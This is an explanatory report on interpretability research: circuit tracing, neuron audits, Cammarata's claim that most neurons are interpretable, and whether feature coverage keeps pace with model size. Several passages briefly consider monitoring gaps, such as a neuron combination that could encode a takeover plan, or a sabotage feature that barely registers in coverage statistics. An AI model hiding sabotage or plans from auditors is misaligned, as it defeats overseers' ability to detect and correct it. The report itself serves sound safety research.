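Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix built from the head's weights, *v* is a feature's direction and *a* is its strength. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs, which researchers can sort by size to find the few that matter most.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each influence in the graph. This is impractical with transcoders because an edge may skip several layers. In a model with 20 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced influence only between neighbouring layers.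 But this makes edges through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so they may be harder to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. Two alternatives that replaced or rebuilt the attention output accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

Their first example was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The new method found an earlier step, in which heads copy from "Aunt" to "Sally" the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names.

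The method also filled the gap in the World War II question. Certain attention heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), features for the concept of opposites help direct the heads that turn "small" into "large". Suppressing those features made Haiku output words for "small".

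Attention is still partly unexplained. A head's scores for different tokens compete, so a full explanation must include why the head didn't attend more to other tokens. The method computes the relevant numbers, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues also did not account for word order, which would matter if the passage mentioned several aunts. The figure of a quarter of prompts predates this work, so the success rate may now be higher.

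### Replications on small models

Most replications outside Anthropic have used small models, partly because larger ones require more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

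*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which reached 59% token accuracy. That is close to Anthropic's 50%, although the models and possibly the test prompts differ.

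The graph led to features related to large numbers and later dates, one of which also responded to a year in Roman numerals. But some didn't behave like the known neurons. The most influential feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire had picked these features from a single prompt about 1711, which may explain why that last feature was so narrow. The method found relevant parts, but these results alone wouldn't have been enough to reconstruct the rule the neurons follow.

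Shared tools make further replications easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* offers free cross-layer transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and for Gemma 2 2B, so other researchers can make graphs without training their own.

In the November forum post *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) set out to replace attention in GPT-2 as well. The method uses separate transcoders for the queries and keys, for the information the heads carry, and for the MLP blocks. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active on each token. Features would then replace every component of the model, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

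### Larger models and longer texts in 2026

Computing a graph is now fast once someone has trained the transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each graph took from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the largest. To fit the graphs in memory, it traced only the 7,500 most influential features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended tracing to images by training transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts pictures and text, but it still relied on human experts to work out the final circuit from each graph.

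Patel, Zhang and Hu automated much of that reading in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). They gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and had it sort the features into groups, called supernodes. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the intermediate step. They then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically and used another language model to flag the ones a person should examine.

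This removes much of the labour, but the 97% doesn't replace the earlier figure of a quarter. In the capitals task, the expected intermediate step is known in advance, and the method already handled prompts of this kind well. The machine-made groups scored as well as human ones on automated interpretability metrics, but similar metrics have given high scores to features from random networks. Grouping also can't recover anything hidden in the error nodes.

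Long texts remain difficult to trace because each graph explains one token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addresses this by tracing only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and building a compact graph for each sentence. This method depends on choosing the right tokens and leaves the rest of the text untraced. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces through a model's own neurons, which takes less compute because it avoids training transcoders.

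According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

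## Audits of individual neurons and weights

Dictionaries of features only approximate a model, and whatever they miss ends up in an error term. Studying the model's own neurons avoids this problem, because the neurons do the computing in an MLP block and their number is known. An audit can report the fraction of examined neurons that someone can explain. Published values range from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026, but much of that rise is unrelated to the models.

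### OpenAI's simulation test

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to audit GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. The audit had three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. A model that saw only the explanation predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
3. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

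According to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the best-known result is that explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. Capturing half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and real activations.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no clear meaning. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the predicting model may have applied a good explanation badly. Researchers have since improved the descriptions. Arora and colleagues report that, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, researchers had a language model write 20 descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activity.

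By then most of the field had moved on to learned features. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives the reasons: a neuron can mix several meanings, studies listed neurons without stating a threshold, and readings from one study did not carry over to the next.

### One main job for 90% of neuron poles

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons in language models directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

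A pole is one of the two signs of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the incoming vector *x*, and then adds a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream in proportion to the result:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{update} = a\,w$$

SiLU is a gate that lets positive numbers through almost unchanged and shrinks very negative ones to nearly zero. When the gate is open, *a* can still be positive or negative, depending on *u* · *x*. A positive activation adds *w* and a negative one subtracts it, so they push the model in opposite directions, and different inputs may trigger them.

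Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some of the neurons are oddly specific, such as one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates, after working with modern AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 70% and 1.7%.

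### The cat-and-car neuron

The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long treated it as a standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that would account for the neuron responding to both.

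Cammarata now thinks the feature shared by cats and cars is a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the older description, a detector of cats and cars, remains true, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but it may not be enough to predict exactly which images activate it.

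Cammarata argues that most of the other apparent mixtures come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that responds to one thing extends during training to something similar, and then to something similar to that. One neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up also firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last things have little in common. Superposition, in contrast, would put unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

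Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs turn out to respond to a single pattern when a person looks at the inputs more carefully. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. The base64 strings decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali also translated to "pr", according to long quotations in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

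Bad architecture can also make neurons hard to interpret. When Cammarata's team first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata then retrained it with architectural improvements other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. After that, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that the architecture caused the problem in that model. It's weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and must store far more facts.

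### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The model, the unit and the test all changed:

| Share explained | Model | Unit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, all 307,200 | One short explanation captures over half the variance |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, a random 500 | The neuron has one main meaning |
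| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two rows describe the same network, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools or an easier test. Scoring today's explanations of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 simulation method would separate the two causes.

The tests can easily give different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's strongest activations all concern the *Titanic* but account for only 40% of the variance in its activity, with the rest spread over thousands of weak activations. An explanation that mentions only the *Titanic* captures at most 40% of the variance, so the neuron fails the 2023 test, but a judge who looks mainly at the strong activations would say it has one main job. The 40% figure is hypothetical, but Cammarata found a *Titanic*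 neuron whose weak activations extend to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period.

Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the share that appear to have a single function. A neuron whose positive pole responded to legal Latin and whose negative pole responded to rain would have two functions, but each pole would count as having one. If 90% of poles had a single function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles.

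Cammarata says the share depends on the layer, how weak an activation is included, and what counts as one function. For example, detecting closely related idioms in two languages could count as one function or two. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. That is an even easier standard, since a neuron with two related functions can meet it. An audit can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. An automated tool listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it considered only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detects that the next word is "boat".

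Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. When measuring coverage, though, the result depends on the threshold. *Calibrated concept profiles* proposes that anyone who reads neurons directly should state the set of inputs, the unit of measurement, the resolution of the reading and the conditions under which it is valid. With those fixed, researchers could repeat a reading on another version of a model and compare the results.

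### Whether the weak activations matter

An auditor can reasonably ignore weak activations if they hardly affect what a model does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, published on 10 November. They describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token, set the others to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose.

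One audit used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. On the invented training curve used earlier, where ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.2, a rise from 2.00 to 2.06 is equivalent to training with about half as much compute.

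The result is also narrow, because the test covered only one model and left its shared expert, which processes every token, untouched (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Including the shared expert under the same rule raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12%. Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no separate experts, must keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons to stay within the same rise in loss.

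Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that a component called the router sends there, so their input is less varied. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A labelling study to test the 90% figure itself is still to come.

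Tigges and colleagues also ask what role a neuron plays, rather than how many concepts it has. They group a neuron's activations into modes, based on the context in which it fires and why it fires. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), summarises the finding that most neurons have only one mode. Exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions, and the tests of those descriptions include simulation, the method that produced the 1.7% figure.

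### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

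Cammarata would treat the neuron whose examples run from "iy" to "do it yourself" as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar, and thinks calling a neuron polysemantic often just means nobody has found a good explanation yet. But a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would be unlikely to predict "do it yourself". Finding a common theme after seeing all the examples is much easier, and a determined auditor could probably find one in some random mixtures. A fair test would give the auditor both real neurons and random combinations of neurons without revealing which was which. Tigges and colleagues include baselines made from random directions, which is the right kind of comparison.

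*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines the concepts that neurons add to the residual stream on particular inputs, instead of what activates the neurons. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The same neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different inputs.

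One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These contexts share only the name, so a list of what activates the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, even though its output is simple. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, which suggests that audits based only on inputs can miss a neuron's main effect.

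Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Even by Cammarata's figures, a model with a million neurons would have between 40,000 and 80,000 poles that nobody understands. The other 90% are not fully explained either, because a pole with one main function can still do something different on rare inputs. Those are the inputs that matter to an auditor looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour.

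Nanda's objection about combinations would hold even if every neuron's label were perfect. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks that, when they fire together, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Their individual labels wouldn't reveal this. Even 100 active neurons form 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the model does rely on combinations of neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging for simple recall, where a reader can guess what the parts are for, but a plan that a model builds from many steps might be harder to recognise. Cammarata replies more generally that each neuron people explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so explaining a whole network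 may be easier than explaining only the most important parts.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This is an expert's estimate, not the result of an audit. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a short label for a neuron doesn't explain how thousands of neurons work together. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch.

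### Circuits made of neurons

Circuit tracing is one way to study combinations, and researchers had generally assumed that it needed learned features because diagrams built from neurons would be unmanageably large. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The team ranked neurons by their influence on this choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. They scored each circuit on faithfulness, which is like loss recovered but measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, relative to a baseline with every neuron set to its average. They also removed only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

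About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which made the circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, which calculates it on a simplified linear copy of the model. They scored the final circuits on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the copy being accurate everywhere.

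The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment from circuit tracing on a version of the model trained for chat. The trace found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any one group changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states.

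Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this kind. Some of the labels fit loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons are only 9% of those in the trace, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

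Neurons and learned features may give similar diagrams because they are often nearly the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies many transcoder features that closely match a single neuron. For these features, using the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature would fire on each token gave a median AUC of at least 0.977 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction).

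The match is harder to see for weaker features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, when a matched feature was the strongest on a token, its neuron typically ranked about 12th among the layer's neurons. When the feature ranked 32nd, its neuron ranked about 250th, so an auditor who looked only at the most active neurons would miss it. Because transcoder features and neurons overlap, adding the share of a model explained by each would count many of the same parts twice.

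### Splitting up the weights

A neuron audit covers only the MLP blocks, so it leaves out the attention heads. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which include those of both. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire developed it in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026). The basic idea is to write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

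$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the incoming vector *x* lies along one direction, $v_c$, and outputs a proportional amount along another, $u_c$. In an idealised case, $v_c$ might represent "Dallas" and $u_c$ "Texas". A matrix can be decomposed like this in infinitely many ways, so the researchers train the decomposition to use as few subcomponents as possible on any given input. Removing the others should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

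The subcomponents are attractive for measuring coverage because they must add up to the original weights, which determine what the model does on every input, including inputs no researcher has tried. A dictionary of features, by contrast, depends on the text its autoencoder was trained on. A researcher could report the share of subcomponents whose role people understand, but without weighting, a subcomponent that matters on few inputs would count as much as one that matters on many.

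The method also provides some evidence against superposition in MLP neurons, because it finds fewer live subcomponents than neurons. A good decomposition should find more if an MLP block packed many more mechanisms than neurons into its weights. This is one reason Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The subcomponent count is suggestive, but a decomposition trained to use few subcomponents could merge several rare mechanisms into one or miss them.

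## Whether coverage keeps up with model size

Every coverage figure in the previous sections describes one model at one moment. Whether coverage rises or falls from one generation of models to the next depends on how fast the models and the dictionaries built for them grow, and nobody has reliably measured either rate.

### Two growth rates

Let *N* be the number of weights in a model. Suppose the number of features in the model grows as *N* to the power *a*, and the number that researchers know grows as *N* to the power *b*. Then, for some constant *c*,

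$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{known features}}{\text{all features}} = c\,\frac{N^{b}}{N^{a}} = c\,N^{\,b-a}$$

When *a* equals *b*, model size cancels out and coverage stays constant. If researchers know 34 million of a model's 1 billion features, they have covered 3.4% of them. If the next model has 2 billion features and they find 68 million, coverage is still 3.4%, but the number of unknown features has doubled from 966 million to 1.93 billion.

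If the two exponents differ, coverage changes quickly as models grow. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a model 100 times larger has 100 times as many features, but researchers know only 10 times as many as before, so coverage falls from 3.4% to 0.34%. With the exponents swapped, it would rise to 34%.

The exponent *a* is a property of trained models, but *b* depends mostly on spending. A company can raise *b* by buying more computing time for its interpretability team, or lower it by giving the team other work. Anthropic's team, for example, has moved away from trying to break models down completely.

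The compute needed to keep up grows faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues reason that it grows with the square of a dictionary's size, so a dictionary with ten times as many features takes 100 times as much compute to train. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. For GPT-4, the number of tokens a dictionary needed before its error stopped falling grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. Compute would then grow as the power 1.65, or about 45 times for a tenfold larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues warn that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than features indefinitely, because each feature would eventually receive almost no training signal. Rare features also hardly affect reconstruction error, so a low error is little evidence that a dictionary includes them.

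Even at the higher rate, a complete dictionary for one layer may be practical to train. Developers usually increase a model's training data roughly in proportion to its size, so a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of weights, a complete dictionary for one layer would require a fairly steady fraction of that compute. But larger models also have more layers and longer activation vectors, and both increase that fraction.

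### Counting features or counting their use

The 3.4% gives equal weight to a feature that fires on every page and one that fires once in a billion tokens. Weighting each feature by how often the model uses it gives a very different picture. Suppose, for illustration, that feature use follows Zipf's law, under which the second most common feature fires half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If researchers know the *n* most common of *M* features, their share of all use is

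$$\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.58}{\ln M + 0.58}$$

| Known features | All features | Coverage by count | Coverage by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 billion | 1% | 78% |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 1% | 80% |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% | 73% |

When both totals grow tenfold, coverage by count stays at 1% and coverage by use rises slightly. In the last row, the known features are a much smaller share of the total, but coverage by use is only five percentage points lower than at the start.

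The example assumes that researchers find the most common features first. The frequency threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet and the theorem by Peng and colleagues both support this assumption.

The 78% depends heavily on Zipf's law, which gives a slope of −1 when feature frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues made this plot for some of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries and measured slopes of −0.74 for a dictionary of 16,000 features and −0.57 for one of 32,000. If those slopes held down to the billionth feature, the most common 1% would account for only 30% or 14% of use, respectively. Both figures would stay the same if the two totals grew tenfold. Extending the slopes to a billion features is speculative because they come from ranks 100 to 10,000 in small dictionaries, but the most common 1% of features could plausibly account for anywhere from 14% to 78%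 of use.

Coverage weighted by use can also be high even when important features remain unknown. A feature that fires only when a model is about to sabotage something would add almost nothing to the weighted total.

### How many features a larger model needs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that most scaling studies enlarge the dictionary while keeping the model fixed. These studies measure the effect of a bigger dictionary, so they don't show how many features a bigger model has.

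Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models with the same design and training setup as GPT-4 but different amounts of training compute. Each dictionary allowed 32 active features per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

The slower fall in error matters more than the higher starting point. Suppose the part of the error that extra features can remove shrinks as the number of features to the power −0.2. Halving it then takes 32 times as many features. If the power is −0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. These exponents are invented. Gao and colleagues' result supports the direction of the effect, but they did not give a figure for how the real exponent changes with model size.

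Fixing the number of active features may exaggerate the effect. A larger model probably represents more things at once on each token, so a limit of 32 would hurt it more. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, the exponent is about 0.16 with 32 active features and 0.22 with 128. Halving the removable error therefore takes about 71 times as many features with a limit of 32 and about 23 times as many with a limit of 128. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 would help a dictionary keep up, but people would have to read four times as many active features on each token.

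Anthropic's transcoders fit the same pattern. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was larger than the one for the 18-layer research model but less accurate. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled series would be.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect larger models to have more features. It argues that the smooth improvement of models with size implies that a larger model learns some part of the data that a smaller one never would, even with unlimited training data. In tests on an artificial mixture of tasks, the smaller models used their neurons for frequent or simple tasks. If language models behave similarly, the features that a larger model adds are mostly for rare or complicated things, and they would lower coverage by count much more than coverage by use.

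The mix of features may also change with model size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features that respond to a single token, which are among the easiest to name. With each tenfold increase in model size, their share of the dictionary fell to about a third of its previous value, while the share of features with several meanings stayed constant. The trend is based on three models, and single-token features made up only around 1% of the dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, so losing most of them would barely change the total.

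Even within one model, a larger dictionary helps some layers much more than others. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The benefit of adding features was high at the input, dropped to a low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. At that peak, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the one Gao and colleagues had measured for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. The GPT-4 result may therefore come from an unusually favourable layer, and a dictionary for GPT-4's middle layers might have improved more slowly as features were added.

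Nobody knows how many features even one frontier model has. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the 16-million-feature dictionary, suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may take "billions or trillions of features". Sixteen million is 1.6% of a billion and 0.0016% of a trillion. Because the total for a single model is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, researchers can't tell whether it doubled in the next model.

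### Extra features that add no concepts

A dictionary can also grow without revealing much that is new, because it may spend many features on small pieces of one feature manifold, a concept that occupies several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on one concept falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when the autoencoder gives it *m* features. The number of concepts *D* that a dictionary of *n* features discovers then grows as

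$$D \propto n \quad\text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad\qquad D \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \quad\text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

In the first case, the number of concepts a dictionary learns grows in proportion to its size. In the second, the dictionary can reduce its error more by cutting common manifolds into finer pieces than by learning rare concepts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many features reveal only five times as many concepts. If researchers enlarged their dictionaries in proportion to model size, *b* would then be 0.7 instead of 1.

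The true values are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial manifolds shaped like hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. When they varied the points' distances from the centre, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this the best argument that manifolds may do little harm in practice.

They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on the Gemma slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so those slopes would make α negative, which is the harmless case. They also estimate α from the rate at which language models improve with size, which gives 0.07 to 0.34. With a β of 0.05, the discovery exponent would then be between 0.78 and 0.98, a fairly mild loss. Both estimates are indirect, because a dictionary's features don't correspond one to one with the model's concepts.

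The researchers also looked for signs of crowding, since features that split up the same small manifold should point in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few features had a neighbour that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were all dead. Those dictionaries therefore don't seem to have extreme crowding.

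A milder version occurs in real models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as days of the week, colours, temperatures and years in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the model's activations along each manifold, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, and found that its predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses these manifolds. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and counted how many features each needed to rebuild a manifold.

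An ideal dictionary would use a few features that together span the whole manifold. The real dictionaries needed many more features than the manifold had dimensions, and those features partly duplicated one another. When the concept was calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. The dictionary preserves the information, but a person reading one feature at a time would probably not recognise the concept.

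A count of known features can therefore overstate the number of known concepts. The study covers only one layer of one model, so it does not establish that the overstatement gets worse in larger models. Grouping the features afterwards recovers some of the lost concepts. One method, which groups features that fire together, found the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without prior information about them, as well as a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as unreliable. Goodfire has proposed block-sparse featurizers, which are designed to treat a concept with several dimensions as one unit from the start.

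Curved manifolds can also leave an error that extra features barely reduce, because a few features can only combine into a flat surface, which fits a curved one imperfectly. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial manifolds whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature had more influence on the error that remained with the largest dictionary. Dictionaries rebuilt perfectly flat manifolds almost exactly. In the Gemma models, layers with more curvature also gained less from extra features.

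### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists some of the largest and broadest published efforts.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Features in the largest dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's one-layer model | Tiny (512 neurons) | 131,072 | The only layer |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Secret | 34 million, about 12 million live | One |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Secret | 16 million, 7% dead | One |
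| 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | About 1 million at three layers, 128,000 elsewhere | All 42 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Secret | 30 million, shared among all layers | All, MLP blocks only |
| 2025–26 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | Not published | One |
| 2026 | Largest model in Qwen-Scope | 35 billion | Up to 128,000 per layer | All |

We can't draw a trend line from these rows. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the sizes of their models secret, so *N* is unknown for the three largest dictionaries. The rows also mix sparse autoencoders with a transcoder, and single-layer dictionaries with ones that cover a whole model. They also leave out any unpublished dictionaries that companies have built.

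The largest published dictionary grew about 260-fold between 2023 and 2024, but no later one in the table is bigger. Researchers have instead covered more layers and more models. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, lists dictionaries for dozens of open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 4. Its search covers 50 million features and other directions in total, less than one and a half times the size of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The newest frontier models probably have more features than Claude 3 Sonnet did. If so, public coverage by count has fallen since 2024, though coverage by use could have stayed about level.

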